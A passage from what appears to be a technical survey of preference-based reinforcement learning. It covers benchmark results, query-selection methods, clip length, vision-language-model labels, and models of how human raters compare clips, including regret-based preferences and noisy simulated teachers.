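In the medium maze, by contrast, the constant reward scored −16 and a reward learned from 15 well-chosen comparisons scored 86, so that result does depend on the labels. Six volunteers also taught the agent the goal in this maze, and the best way of choosing queries gave a raw score of 122.6, against 134.6 for the true reward.

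Not all the D4RL locomotion results should be dismissed. Even with the true reward, the algorithm in Shin's table made poor use of some data. A policy trained on recordings of an expert Cheetah scored only 468, far less than one trained on recordings of a half-trained Cheetah. An algorithm that fails to exploit a good reward also loses little when the reward is useless. The reward clearly mattered on the Hopper's replay data in *Uni-RLHF*, where implicit Q-learning scored 97.4 with the true reward but 22.7 with one reward model trained on crowd labels. But with a zero reward, implicit Q-learning also reduces to copying the data, so a claim of success needs a control run with a constant reward or plain imitation. The *Uni-RLHF* table includes neither.

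Some newer work avoids the problem by using different data. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* relies mainly on DeepMind Control instead of D4RL, with 2,000 simulated comparisons. The recordings come from agents that explored without a task, so they contain little competent behaviour to copy.

In *PAWS*, Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026) present a method that imitates recorded clips, giving more weight to those that score highly under a model trained on comparisons. They tested it on ten Meta-World tasks, with recordings from four policies that ranged from poor to good, and included plain imitation as a baseline. The table gives average success rates in per cent over ten runs.

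| Method | 50 labels | 500 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | 46.2 | 57.3 |
| Implicit Q-learning with learned per-step scores | 48.9 | 70.7 |
| Preference Transformer | 50.1 | 73.5 |
| PAWS | 50.8 | 78.3 |

The comparisons add at most a few points to what imitation achieves alone with 50 labels, and about 13 to 21 points with 500. With 500 labels, PAWS succeeds 98% of the time on Door Open, compared with 52% for imitation, but only about 55% of the time on Lever Pull and Push Back. The reported figures are all somewhat optimistic because they use each run's best smoothed result during training. The main results show that the labels help, but they include no policy trained offline on the true reward, so they don't measure the remaining gap.

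### What error-free simulated labels can test

Most of the scores above depend on a program that always gives the "right" answer. Its labels require no human effort, so researchers can repeat each run many times and give every method the same quality of feedback. Such labels are suitable for comparing algorithms and for checking whether a method works when its assumptions about the teacher hold, but they are much less useful for predicting how many answers a person would have to give.

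Human labels can give better results than error-free simulated ones, as they did on Ant and Enduro. A simulated teacher is error-free only about the reward earned inside the clip. If neither clip of Enduro shows any overtaking, the program labels the pair a tie, while a person may notice that one car is catching up with the traffic. Yuan, Hao and colleagues similarly describe the program's labels as noise-free but short-sighted on the D4RL data sets where crowd labels gave better results. A method that fails with simulated labels might therefore still succeed with people who reward progress.

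Tests with error-free labels can also make a method look better than it would with some labels wrong, and ranking methods by these tests doesn't show how much their returns fall as errors increase. In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, PEBBLE's average return on Hammer was about 2,480 with 10% of labels wrong, 1,610 with 20% and 440 with 30%.

Not all simulated teachers use the true reward, either. In the main experiments of Taranovic and colleagues, the program chose whichever clip's actions an expert policy was more likely to take. This requires information about how an expert would act at every step, which a person watching a video usually doesn't have.

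Ten people also provided 50 comparisons each for each of two tasks. PAWS again did better, with success rates of 56% on Button Press and 86% on Door Open, against 45% and 74% for imitation. With 50 simulated labels, PAWS had scored 82% on Button Press and 65% on Door Open. Imitation shifted in the same directions between the two tests, from 69% to 45% on Button Press and from 48% to 74% on Door Open, so the change from simulated to human preferences can't be the only reason for the difference. The ranking of the methods is therefore more trustworthy than their scores.

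## How can the number of human comparisons be kept small?

A simulated teacher can answer 50,000 queries with very little computation, but a person would need more than 40 hours. Researchers have tried to reduce the time people spend by choosing queries more carefully, adjusting the length of the clips, reusing answers, and replacing the person with a vision-language model.

In principle, choosing queries well can greatly reduce the number of comparisons needed. Suppose a walker's reward has one unknown weight between 0 and 1, which trades speed against staying upright. Comparing a fast, wobbly clip with a slow, steady one shows whether the weight is above or below some threshold, which depends on how fast and how wobbly the clips are. If the program always finds a pair whose threshold halves the remaining range, ten error-free answers narrow the weight to an interval of width 1/1,024. If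 the thresholds fall at random over the whole range, the remaining interval shrinks to that average width only after about 2,000 answers.

A neural network has thousands of weights, though, and the program can only ask about clips the agent has already produced. The savings in experiments are much smaller, and on some tasks there are none.

### Ways to choose a query

The simplest method is uniform sampling, which draws pairs of clips at random from the stored behaviour. Most alternatives start with a larger random batch and keep the pairs that look most informative. Christiano and colleagues used one called disagreement sampling. They drew ten times as many pairs as they needed, used each of their three reward models to predict the probability that the person would prefer the first clip, and kept the pairs with the highest variance in these predictions.

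The table shows how it would treat three made-up pairs. It also gives two other measures of uncertainty, both in bits.

| Pair | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Variance | Entropy of the average | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear winner | 95% | 93% | 97% | 0.0003 | 0.29 | 0.004 |
| Toss-up | 50% | 52% | 48% | 0.0003 | 1.00 | 0.001 |
| Disputed | 90% | 50% | 10% | 0.107 | 1.00 | 0.35 |

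Disagreement sampling picks the disputed pair. Entropy sampling, the default in PEBBLE, looks for pairs whose outcome is hard to predict, so their predicted probability is close to 50%. For a predicted probability P, the entropy is

$$H(P) = -P\log_2 P - (1-P)\log_2(1-P)$$

The entropy of the predicted answer is highest, at 1 bit, when P, the predicted probability that the person prefers the first segment, is 50%. If the program calculates entropy from the average of the three models' predictions, a pair that every model puts at 50% gets the same score as a pair on which the models disagree but their predictions average 50%. Because the models agree about the first pair, the person's answer to it will provide very little evidence about which model is right.

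Expected information gain corrects for this by subtracting the average entropy of the individual predictions:

$$I = H(\bar{P}) - \frac{1}{3}\sum_{i=1}^{3} H(P_i)$$

Here P̄ is the average of the three predictions. Suppose the program initially assigns the three models equal probabilities of being right. If the person prefers the first clip of the disputed pair, model 1's probability rises from 33% to 60% and model 3's falls to 7%. The same answer for the toss-up leaves all three probabilities between 32% and 35%.

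A query can be informative about the reward without helping the agent. For example, the reward models might disagree about which of two falls is worse, but settling this would not help a walker that has already learned to avoid both. The ideal measure of a query is its expected value of information, which is how much the answer is expected to improve the agent's performance. Lee and colleagues explain in the PEBBLE paper that this is intractable because it requires averaging over all the trajectories that the updated policy might produce. Disagreement and entropy are substitutes that take less computation and can be used to find queries likely to change the reward model.

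Coverage-based sampling chooses queries for variety, without using the reward model's predictions. In *B-Pref*, Lee and colleagues joined the states of both clips in a query into one vector and measured the distances between the vectors of different queries. They then greedily chose queries so that every candidate was reasonably close to a chosen one. This should prevent a batch of near-identical queries, which is a risk when the program picks the 100 most disputed pairs at once. The distance measure is crude, because swapping the two clips gives a different vector for the same query.

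### Where selection helps

Christiano and colleagues compared disagreement sampling with uniform sampling on simulated robot tasks and Atari games. They used 700 simulated labels and five runs for each robot task, and 5,500 simulated labels and three runs for each Atari game. On some tasks, choosing queries by disagreement made performance worse. They call disagreement sampling "a crude approximation", which is fair because it estimates uncertainty from only three networks.

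The PEBBLE experiments suggest that selecting which pairs to label helps mainly on harder tasks. On Quadruped, disagreement and entropy sampling both did better than uniform sampling with 1,400 labels. On Walker and Cheetah they gave no benefit, and Lee and colleagues note that Ibarz and colleagues had observed something similar. Likewise, the choice of method made little difference on Drawer Close and Window Open, two of the simpler robot-arm tasks, while disagreement and entropy generally did better on the others. Random pairs probably contain enough information on easy tasks.

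*B-Pref* compared six methods: the four above that take little computation (uniform, disagreement, entropy and coverage), and two hybrids that first select uncertain pairs and then choose a varied subset of them. Lee and colleagues ran each one ten times on Quadruped. Disagreement and entropy again performed best. The methods that used coverage did no better than uniform sampling and took longer to choose the queries. So either repetitive batches were not a serious problem, or this distance measure couldn't fix them. The comparison used only Quadruped, the task on which selection had already helped in the PEBBLE paper.

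In *B-Pref*, with a simulated teacher that declared ties, disagreement and entropy sampling led to more ties than the other methods but still produced policies with higher returns. Lee and colleagues suggest that uncertain queries give the reward model more information even when the answer is a tie. However, the simulated teacher recognises ties perfectly, whereas a person who sees many nearly equal clips may guess, and wrong labels considerably reduced PEBBLE's performance in the same benchmark. Selecting queries by uncertainty could therefore increase the error rate with human raters. None of these three comparisons used human labels.

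The timing of the queries seems to matter less. Lee and colleagues tested three schedules for PEBBLE with the same total number of error-free labels. The first kept the number of queries per session constant, the second started with twice as many and then decreased, and the third started with half as many and then increased. In most environments, neither changing schedule gave a large gain over the constant one. These results don't show that all the labels can be collected at the start, because even the schedule with the most early queries included some later in training. Labelling only the untrained policy's behaviour had failed badly in 2017.

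### Asking about behaviour the agent might adopt

All these methods can waste queries on old behaviour. If an agent has taken 500,000 steps, a clip drawn uniformly from its history has a 2% chance of coming from the latest 10,000 steps, and there is a 0.04% chance that both clips in a pair do. The reward model may be very uncertain about clumsy early behaviour that the policy stopped producing long ago.

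*Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduces QPA, which takes its queries from the most recent trajectories so that the labels improve the reward model on the current policy's behaviour. It also trains the policy more on recent experience. The paper reports substantially better use of both labels and interaction with the environment. The 2017 method already showed raters fairly recent behaviour, so QPA partly restores what off-policy learning with a large buffer had lost. The drawback is that recent clips leave out behaviour the policy has stopped trying. If an early reward model wrongly discouraged a good gait, queries about current behaviour may never bring it back.

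UBP2, the planning method of Nabail and colleagues, searches the whole replay buffer instead of a small random batch, so it can still select an old clip of a promising gait. It favours pairs of clips with high predicted reward and high reward-model uncertainty. A bad fall therefore gets a low priority even if the models' predictions of its reward differ. In the robot-arm experiments described earlier, this way of choosing queries raised UBP2's average success rate by about 7 percentage points, a moderate gain, though the labels were again simulated and free of errors. The result suggests that it is worth considering a query's relevance to good behaviour as well as the reward model's uncertainty.

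### How long a clip should be

A preference label contains at most one bit of information, however long the clips are. Longer clips spread that bit over more predicted rewards, but the label also covers more behaviour. In the 2017 experiments, longer clips were more useful per answer but less useful per frame. Longer clips are therefore better when the number of answers is limited, and shorter ones when the rater's time is limited, unless the rater spends most of that time working out what the clip shows.

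Suppose a rater needs two seconds to get oriented and one second for every second of clip. In an hour, they can answer 1,200 queries about one-second clips or about 510 about five-second clips. The longer clips show more behaviour in total, but each answer about them has to be more than twice as informative for them to be worth using.

Longer clips must help for some reason besides being easier for people to understand, because the tests of single steps in 2017 and in the PEBBLE paper used simulated teachers, which need no context to add up rewards. Lee and colleagues attribute the PEBBLE result to the extra context that longer clips provide for reward learning. A simpler possibility is that one label comparing two 50-step clips trains the network on 100 state-action pairs, and errors in crediting individual steps average out over many labels.

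Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *SP3O*, analyse the choice of length mathematically. Their method trains a policy without a reward model, so the result doesn't apply directly to the methods above. They assume that raters judge a clip by its discounted rewards plus their own estimate of how well the agent will do afterwards, and that this estimate may be wrong by up to ν. For clips of L steps and a budget of N steps shown to the rater, the error in the estimated value of a policy is, with probability 1 − δ, at most

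$$\frac{\sqrt{(L/N)\,\ln(2/\delta)}}{1-\gamma} + \nu\,\gamma^{L-1}$$

The first term grows with L, because the same budget covers fewer clips when they are longer, which makes the average over them less precise. The second term shrinks with L, because the rater's guess about the future comes later when clips are longer and is therefore discounted more heavily. The following values of the bound assume γ = 0.9, ν = 2 and δ = 0.05.

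| Clip length | Budget of 10,000 steps | Budget of 100,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 2.19 | 2.06 |
| 10 steps | 1.38 | 0.97 |
| 20 steps | 1.13 | 0.54 |
| 40 steps | 1.25 | 0.42 |

The best clip length in the table is 20 steps with the smaller budget and 40 with the larger. Assmus and colleagues tested this prediction on the simulated Cheetah with clips of 5 to 40 steps and six budgets. The best length increased with the budget, as the bound implies. They averaged over 4,000 random seeds, so even a small effect would have shown up.

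The bound assumes that each clip's value is known apart from the error ν in the rater's estimate, so it omits the noise from converting yes-or-no answers into numbers. The experiments reduced this noise by asking the simulated teacher about each pair 50 times, which would be impractical with people. The trade-off is still a useful guide, but the best clip lengths from this experiment don't necessarily apply to human raters.

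### Getting more from each answer

Another approach is to create additional training data from the answers already collected. *SURF* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2022) does this in two ways. First, it uses the reward model to label pairs that nobody has judged, and keeps these "pseudo-labels" only when the model predicts with very high confidence which clip a person would prefer. Second, it crops clips that a person has compared to slightly shorter stretches and keeps the original label. In experiments with simulated teachers, these additions allowed PEBBLE to learn more from the same number of real labels.

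Confident pseudo-labels have a limited effect because of the gradient formula given earlier. If the model gives the preferred clip a probability of 99%, the label changes each predicted reward by an amount proportional to 0.01. Many such labels together can still keep the model's predictions consistent across behaviour that no person has judged. But they can't supply a preference the model hasn't learned, and they reinforce the mistake if the model is confidently wrong.

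The risk with cropping is different, because it can make the original label wrong. Suppose one clip earns rewards of 0, 0, 0 and 5, and another earns 1 at each of four steps. The first has the higher total, 5 against 4, but if the last step is cropped from both, the second leads by 3 to 0. Cropping a few steps from long clips rarely causes such reversals if rewards are spread evenly, but they are more likely when most of the reward comes from a single moment.

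Ranking clips in a list gives the order of more pairs than people compare directly. *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (LiRE) builds the list by inserting one clip at a time. A person compares the new clip with one near the middle of the list, then with one in the middle of the remaining half, and so on until the clip's place is found. Ranking 16 clips takes at most 49 comparisons and determines the order of all 120 pairs. The list also gives some information about how strong a preference is. If a person ranks A above B and B above C, then A is probably further ahead of C than of B.

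The 71 extra pairs are less useful than 71 new answers, because they follow from the original 49 and cover the same 16 clips. They also depend on the rater being consistent. If the rater gets the first comparison for a new clip wrong, the clip ends up in the wrong half of the list and several of the implied pairs are wrong too. Asking 49 separate questions would limit each mistake to one pair and could cover up to 98 different clips. Lists therefore suit cases where the rater is fairly reliable and a modest number of clips represents the behaviour well.

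Starting from a reward model trained on related tasks can also reduce the number of new labels. A later section covers this approach along with physical robots.

### Labels from vision-language models

A vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, can replace the human rater altogether. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024) introduced a widely used version in *RL-VLM-F*. Their method gives the model a description of the task and two images from the agent's experience. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* explains that each query takes two calls. The model writes a free-form analysis of the images in the first call, then uses it in the second to choose the image that shows more progress. If the model reports no preference, the method discards the pair. The remaining labels train a standard Bradley-Terry reward model.

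In the 2024 experiments, asking the model to compare two images worked better on every task than asking it for a numerical score or rewarding images according to how closely they matched the task description. Wang and colleagues also checked the model's labels against the true state of the task. The model made more mistakes when the two images showed similar amounts of progress, much as one would expect from a person.

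*Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, the August 2026 paper on ranked lists, tested whether a model can do better by ranking several images in one call. The model was GPT-5.6 Luna with reasoning turned off. After the exploration period, each method received four groups of images in each of 182 training rounds. The groups were pairs for some methods and lists of three, four or five images for others. The program either trained on the whole ranking with the Plackett-Luce model or split it into all its pairs and used Bradley-Terry. The table gives average success rates in per cent over five runs.

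| Labels | Model calls | Drawer Open | Door Close | Button Press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs, one call each | 728 | 89 | 39 | 38 |
| Pairs, two calls each (RL-VLM-F) | 1,456 | 92 | 39 | 28 |
| Lists of 3, Plackett-Luce | 728 | 74 | 40 | 22 |
| Lists of 4, Plackett-Luce | 728 | 86 | 48 | 41 |
| Lists of 5, Plackett-Luce | 728 | 81 | 54 | 26 |
| Lists of 5, split into pairs | 728 | 89 | 47 | 7 |
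| Oracle baseline | – | 86 | 100 | 88 |

Lists showed no clear advantage. A list of five images implies ten pairs, so methods using five-image lists had about 7,280 implied comparisons, ten times as many as the pairwise methods. Yet they did slightly worse or no better on Drawer Open, and worse than single-call pairs on Button Press. Their averages were higher on Door Close, but the standard errors there were 13 to 22 percentage points. The paper emphasises that at least one list length was competitive on each task, but picking the best of three noisy averages after the fact favours the lists.

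Training on whole rankings with Plackett-Luce was not reliably better than splitting them into pairs. The largest difference, 26% against 7% on Button Press, had a p-value of 0.045 before correction for the number of tests and 0.405 after. The second call that RL-VLM-F makes for each pair also brought no consistent benefit. With only one list of three images per round (182 calls in total), the average on Drawer Open was 49% with Plackett-Luce and 55% with pairs, but individual runs ranged from 0% to 100%.

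The gap between these methods and the oracle baseline indirectly indicates label quality. Drawer Open shows no gap, so the labels there were good enough. On Door Close and Button Press, the best method reached only about half the oracle's success rate. Wrong or uninformative labels are a likely cause, although the experiment doesn't separate them from other causes, such as learning a reward from still images. More calls may not help if the labels are wrong, because a model that makes errors on a camera view will probably repeat them.

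The approach also replaces some of the human comparison work with setup work. The researchers had to try several tasks and camera positions, because the models they tested were sensitive to changes in view and struggled with more complex scenes, especially those that involved grasping. They also made the robot transparent so that it wouldn't hide the object, and described what counted as progress on each task. A smaller open model, Qwen3-VL-8B, produced no successful policy in a preliminary test on a reaching task. This form of the method can't judge a gait or a backflip, because single images don't show movement. It can replace hundreds of human answers on a drawer task, where one image shows how far the task has progressed.

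### What theory says about the number of answers

A correct answer to a two-way comparison can at best halve the number of candidate reward functions. Picking one out of 1,000 candidates therefore takes at least ten answers. If the person answers wrongly 10% of the time, each answer provides at most 0.53 bits of information, and the minimum rises to about 19 answers. These are lower limits that assume ideal queries and a known list of candidates, and they don't predict how many answers a neural network trained on real clips will need.

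Ranked lists look better in theory than in the experiments. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* reviews theoretical results that, given enough data, training on a whole ranking uses the data better than splitting it into pairs, and that the advantage of ranking feedback grows with the length of the list if the items are well chosen. Both results assume that the answers follow the Plackett-Luce model. The lack of a clear benefit in the August 2026 experiment doesn't contradict them, because its images were sampled uniformly at random rather than carefully chosen, and a vision-language model's mistakes may not follow the Plackett-Luce model.

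In *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback*, Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2026) analyse Posterior Sampling for Preference Learning (PSPL), an algorithm that chooses its own comparisons. PSPL starts with an existing set of comparisons, which may come from an unreliable rater. It maintains a probability distribution over possible reward functions and another over how the environment might work. In each round it draws two reward functions, each paired with a model of the environment, and finds the best policy for each pair. It then runs both policies, and a rater chooses the better trajectory. If the same policy is best under all the remaining possibilities, more comparisons would help little. Unlike disagreement sampling, PSPL therefore concentrates on uncertainty that affects what the agent should do.

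PSPL has a proven bound on its Bayesian simple regret, which is the expected gap between the final policy and the best one, averaged over the initial distributions. The bound depends on those distributions being right and on the rater's mistakes following the assumed model. Exact posterior sampling is impractical for large problems, so the experiments use an approximation. PSPL also relies on comparisons of whole trajectories, and the 2017 experiments suggest that people take much longer to judge these than short clips.

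Nabail and colleagues prove a different kind of result for UBP2. They bound the cumulative regret, which adds up the agent's shortfall over N episodes:

$$\text{Regret}(N) = \sum_{n=1}^{N} \left[\eta(\pi^*) - \eta(\pi_n)\right]$$

Here η is a policy's expected return, π* is the best policy and πₙ is the policy used in episode n. The bound grows more slowly than N, so the average regret per episode approaches zero. For example, if regret grew like the square root of N, the average after 10,000 episodes would be a tenth of the average after 100.

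This bound counts episodes of interaction, not human answers, so it doesn't show how many comparisons are needed. It also requires the environment and reward to be smooth in a specific mathematical sense, and it assumes Gaussian process models with accurate uncertainty estimates. The experiments used ensembles of neural networks, whose uncertainty estimates aren't guaranteed to be accurate. Finally, the analysis concerns a proxy reward that would produce the same answers as the true one. As the gamble example showed, two reward functions can produce the same answer to every comparison and still lead to different behaviour.

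## Do people judge clips the way the model assumes?

The standard reward model assumes that people usually choose the clip with the larger total reward, and that their mistakes follow a logistic curve. Experiments with people cast doubt on the first assumption. The second may not hold either, because raters also hit the wrong key, disagree with each other and sometimes find two clips impossible to rank.

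### Rewards or decisions

Knox and colleagues argue that people judge how good the agent's decisions were, not how much reward it collected. In one of their examples, an agent receives −1 per step until it reaches a goal. Suppose two clips each last two steps and begin five steps from the goal. In clip A the agent walks towards the goal and ends three steps away, and in clip B it walks the other way and ends seven steps away. Both clips have a partial return of −2, so the standard model predicts that people will choose each one half the time, but almost anyone would choose A.

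Their alternative scores a clip by its regret, which measures how far its actions fall short of optimal behaviour. Let V\*(s) be the best return the agent can expect from state s, and Q\*(s, a) the return it can expect if it takes action a first and then behaves optimally. The regret of a clip is the sum of the differences:

$$\text{regret}(A) = \sum_t \left[V^*(s_t^A) - Q^*(s_t^A, a_t^A)\right]$$

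Each difference is the action's advantage under the optimal policy with its sign reversed, so it is zero for an optimal action and positive for any other. The probability of a choice again follows the logistic function, but now the clip with less regret is the likelier choice:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\left(\text{regret}(B) - \text{regret}(A)\right)$$

In the example, the agent starts in a state with value −5. A step towards the goal has a reward of −1 and leads to a state with value −4, so Q\* is −5 and the regret is 0. A step away has the same reward but leads to a state with value −6, so Q\* is −7 and the regret is 2. The total regret is 0 for clip A and 4 for clip B, so the model predicts that people will choose A 98% of the time.

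If chance plays no part in the task, the values of the states in the middle of the clip cancel:

$$\text{regret}(A) = V^*(s_0^A) - \left[\sum_t R(s_t^A, a_t^A) + V^*(s_n^A)\right]$$

A rater who follows this formula gives the agent credit for the reward it collects and for any improvement in its situation. This is potential-based shaping with the optimal value as the potential. Another example from Knox and colleagues shows why the agent's situation matters. One clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall and ends just before the crash, while the other shows a car escaping a crash with a scrape. The first clip has the higher partial return, because the scrape is the only thing penalized in either clip, but the second has less regret.

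The partial-return and regret models agree when the environment is deterministic, both clips begin in the same state and both end in terminal states. The starting values are then equal and the final values are zero, so the difference in regret equals the difference in partial return. Comparisons of complete runs from the same starting state can meet these conditions, but clips cut from the middle of different runs generally don't.

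Regret also removes some of the ambiguities described earlier. In the gamble between a safe 0 and a risky 11 or −10, the risky action is optimal, so it has no regret even when the agent loses. A rater who follows the regret model therefore prefers both risky clips to the safe one. If the win is worth 9 instead of 11, the same rater prefers the safe clip to both risky ones. The labels differ between the two cases, whereas error-free labels based on partial return are identical. Adding 1.5 to the reward at every step in the goal task would make walking away from the goal optimal, which would reverse the regret model's predictions. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited labels from a rater who follows the regret model always determine which policies are optimal, whether or not the rater makes mistakes.

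This guarantee requires raters to recognise a good decision and to prefer a sensible gamble that lost to a foolish one that paid off. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge by either the decision or the outcome, depending on their instructions and the interface.

### The evidence from people

To find out which model describes people better, Knox and colleagues recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk and taught them a delivery game on a 10 × 10 grid. A van earned $50 for reaching its destination and lost $50 for hitting a sheep, which also ended the game. Each move cost $1 on ordinary road and $2 on brick. Coins were worth $1, and roadblocks cost $1. The workers learned these amounts by driving the van, then each compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. After excluding people who had misunderstood the game, the researchers had 1,812 answers from 50 people.

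They gave each model the game's real rewards, fitted one number to scale them, and measured how well the model predicted answers not used in the fitting. The average cross-entropy loss was 0.62 for partial return, 0.57 for regret and 0.69 for guessing, which correspond to typical probabilities of 54%, 57% and 50% for the recorded answer. Regret is clearly better, but neither model predicts individual answers well, partly because workers could also answer "same" and no model of this form can have a loss below 0.69 on a tie.

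A more direct test used pairs of clips with the same difference in partial return. Among these pairs, people favoured the clip in which the van's situation improved more, with a correlation of at least 0.3 in both groups of pairs large enough to test. If people only added up rewards, changes in the van's situation shouldn't have affected these choices.

The choice of model mattered less for the final policy. Knox and colleagues split the answers into training sets of different sizes and learned a reward from each set under both models. With sets of about 180 answers or more, both models always led to near-optimal driving, although the regret model's policies usually had a slightly higher average return. With sets of about 18 to 90 answers, the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often. The researchers had collected a second batch of answers purely to improve the partial return model's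 results, and without that batch its policies did worse than random driving.

The study provides good evidence that people consider where a clip starts and ends. But it covers only one small game with no element of chance, and the workers knew the rewards and had practised playing. Someone watching a simulated robot with a dozen joints may have much less idea which movements are optimal. The game was designed to include some of this difficulty, since workers could easily spot bad driving but would struggle to find the best route from most squares.

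### When the learned reward is really an advantage

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation for why the standard method works as well as it does, even if people don't judge clips by partial return. The standard loss fits a number to each step so that the sums over clips predict people's choices, but it doesn't require that number to be a reward. If people choose by regret, the function that fits their choices is the optimal advantage, which the reinforcement learning algorithm then treats as a reward.

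An exact advantage function is a very good reward. In every state, the best actions have an advantage of zero and all others have a negative advantage. No policy can collect more than zero in total, and only a policy that always chooses a best action reaches zero. So the optimal policies are the same as under the true reward. In the goal task, a step towards the goal earns 0 and a step away earns −2, so the agent learns immediately whether each move was right. The discount factor no longer affects which policy is best, because the agent never has to give up reward now for more later.

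An agent with an exact advantage function doesn't need reinforcement learning, because it can take the action with the highest advantage in each state. A later section covers methods that use the regret model to learn a policy directly.

A learned advantage function contains errors. According to Knox and colleagues, using it as a reward can change the agent's behaviour only if its highest value in some state isn't exactly zero. How much harm this does depends on loops, stretches of behaviour that return to the state where they began. Suppose the network in the goal task adds 1.1 to every step, an error that comparisons of equally long clips can't reveal. A step forward now earns 1.1 and a step back −0.9. The agent gains 0.2 each time it steps forward and back, so it does best by pacing back and forth forever. If it instead chose the action with the highest value in each state, it would still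 walk to the goal.

An advantage function also depends on the environment in which people made their judgements. If someone closes a door on the way to the goal, a reward of −1 per step remains correct, but the old advantages still give 0 for walking into the door and −2 for turning back, so an agent trained on them would keep pushing against the door.

### Changing the rater instead of the model

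Partial return is much easier to compute than regret because it is only a sum. Computing regret requires the optimal values under the reward function being learned, and these change whenever that function changes. In the 2022 experiments, Knox and colleagues approximated these values by preparing a set of policies in advance and estimating how each would score under any candidate reward. This was manageable on a small grid where the reward was a weighted sum of known features.

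Another option is to keep the simple model and get people to judge clips the way it assumes. The written instructions from 2017 did this to some extent by telling raters to consider only what they saw, which steers them towards partial return. This didn't fully work on Enduro, where raters rewarded progress as well as overtaking.

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested how far people can be steered, mostly with the same delivery game. They tried three interventions:

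- They displayed each clip's partial return or regret next to it. This requires knowing the true reward, so it only tests whether people can be influenced at all.
- They trained people to calculate partial return or regret and to base their choices on it. In one version, people then judged clips from a different game.
- They changed the question. The neutral wording was "Which path do you prefer?" To encourage partial return they asked "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", and to encourage regret, "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

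The table gives the number of people in the steered and control groups. The fourth column shows whether the steered group's labels fitted the intended model better than the control group's did. The last column shows whether a reward learned from the steered group's labels led to near-optimal behaviour more often.

| Intervention | Intended model | People | Labels fit better? | Better policies? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
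| Numbers displayed | Partial return | 39 and 42 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes |
| Numbers displayed | Regret | 43 and 42 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes |
| Training | Partial return | 10 and 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | No, worse |
| Training | Regret | 10 and 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes |
| Training, then a new game | Partial return | 10 and 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes |
| Training, then a new game | Regret | 10 and 10 | No difference | Yes |
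| Question | Partial return | 9 and 9 | Yes (p < 0.05) | Yes |
| Question | Regret | 9 and 9 | Slightly, not significant | Yes |

Changing the question takes no extra effort, but Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues describe its effect as relatively small. The significance tests also treat each label as independent, although each person supplied dozens. With nine or ten people per group, the p-values probably make the results look more certain than they are.

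Training people to use regret didn't carry over to a new game. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues think calculating regret tired people out, and people trained on regret did report more trouble concentrating. There was also less room for improvement, because in the new game the untrained control group already fitted the regret model better than people trained on partial return fitted the partial return model.

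Labels that fit the model better don't always produce a better reward. In the third row, training brought people's choices closer to partial return, but the learned rewards got worse. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the ambiguities of partial return described earlier.

They also tried changing the question in a version of the game where tunnels sent the van to a random exit. In this version, regret differs from a third model, which credits the agent with the value of wherever it happened to end up. They asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to encourage people to follow this third model. The question didn't move people significantly towards it, but did move them significantly towards regret. So an interface can change how people judge clips in a direction the designer can't predict.

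### Simulated teachers that make mistakes

Even a rater who judges clips by partial return will make mistakes. To measure their effect, Lee and colleagues gave the *B-Pref* benchmark a simulated teacher with adjustable faults. For clips of H steps, it prefers clip A with probability

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\left(\beta\left[\sum_{t=1}^{H}\gamma^{H-t} r_t^A - \sum_{t=1}^{H}\gamma^{H-t} r_t^B\right]\right)$$

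Here r is the true reward. The constant β sets how reliably the teacher picks the better clip, from random guessing at β = 0 to no errors as β grows without limit. A value of γ below 1 gives more weight to the end of the clip. Two thresholds determine when the teacher skips a query or declares a tie, and a final setting makes it reverse some of its answers. The benchmark changes one property of the perfect teacher at a time:

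| Teacher | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| Perfect | Always picks the clip with the higher total reward |
| Random | Follows the Bradley-Terry model, with β = 1 |
| Mistaken | Reverses one answer in ten |
| Short-sighted | Gives each step 90% of the weight of the next one |
| Skipping | Gives no answer if neither clip's total reaches a threshold |
| Tying | Calls the clips equal if their totals are close |

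The short-sighted teacher ignores most of a long clip. With 50 steps, the first counts for only 0.6% as much as the last.

Lee and colleagues ran PEBBLE and their version of the 2017 method on two locomotion tasks and two robot-arm tasks. The random teacher, like the mistaken one, often led to poor results for both methods.

The mistaken teacher is as likely to get an obvious comparison wrong as a close one, whereas the Bradley-Terry model treats errors on obvious comparisons as nearly impossible. The random teacher's mistakes follow that model exactly, so a wrong assumption about the teacher can't explain the poor results with that teacher. More likely, a few thousand labels don't contain enough information when many of them are wrong. Because β multiplies the reward, a teacher with β = 1 makes many mistakes on tasks with small rewards and almost none on tasks with large ones.

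Lee and colleagues also tried label smoothing, which trains the network to predict the teacher's choice with a probability of, say, 95% instead of 100%, but it didn't help. This may be because smoothing barely reduces the effect of a wrong label when the model is nearly certain of the right answer. If the model is nearly certain of A and the teacher wrongly picks B, the gradient formula gives a magnitude of about 0.95 for each reward with smoothing and 1 without it. The random-answer term of 2017 reduces that gradient almost to zero.

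Every teacher in the benchmark bases its preferences on the rewards inside the clip. None accounts for whether the agent's situation improved or its decisions were good. A method can therefore do well with all six teachers and still misinterpret the preferences of people who judge by regret.

### Filtering out wrong labels

*RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) uses the reward model's own predictions to find and remove wrong labels. Neural networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorise individual errors, so a label is more likely to be wrong if the partly trained network gives it a very low probability.

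The method derives its threshold from the labels it already trusts. Suppose the loss on correct labels is never above ρ. The model then gives each correct answer a probability of at least e^{−ρ}, which leaves at most 1 − e^{−ρ} for the wrong answer. The loss on a wrong label must therefore be at least

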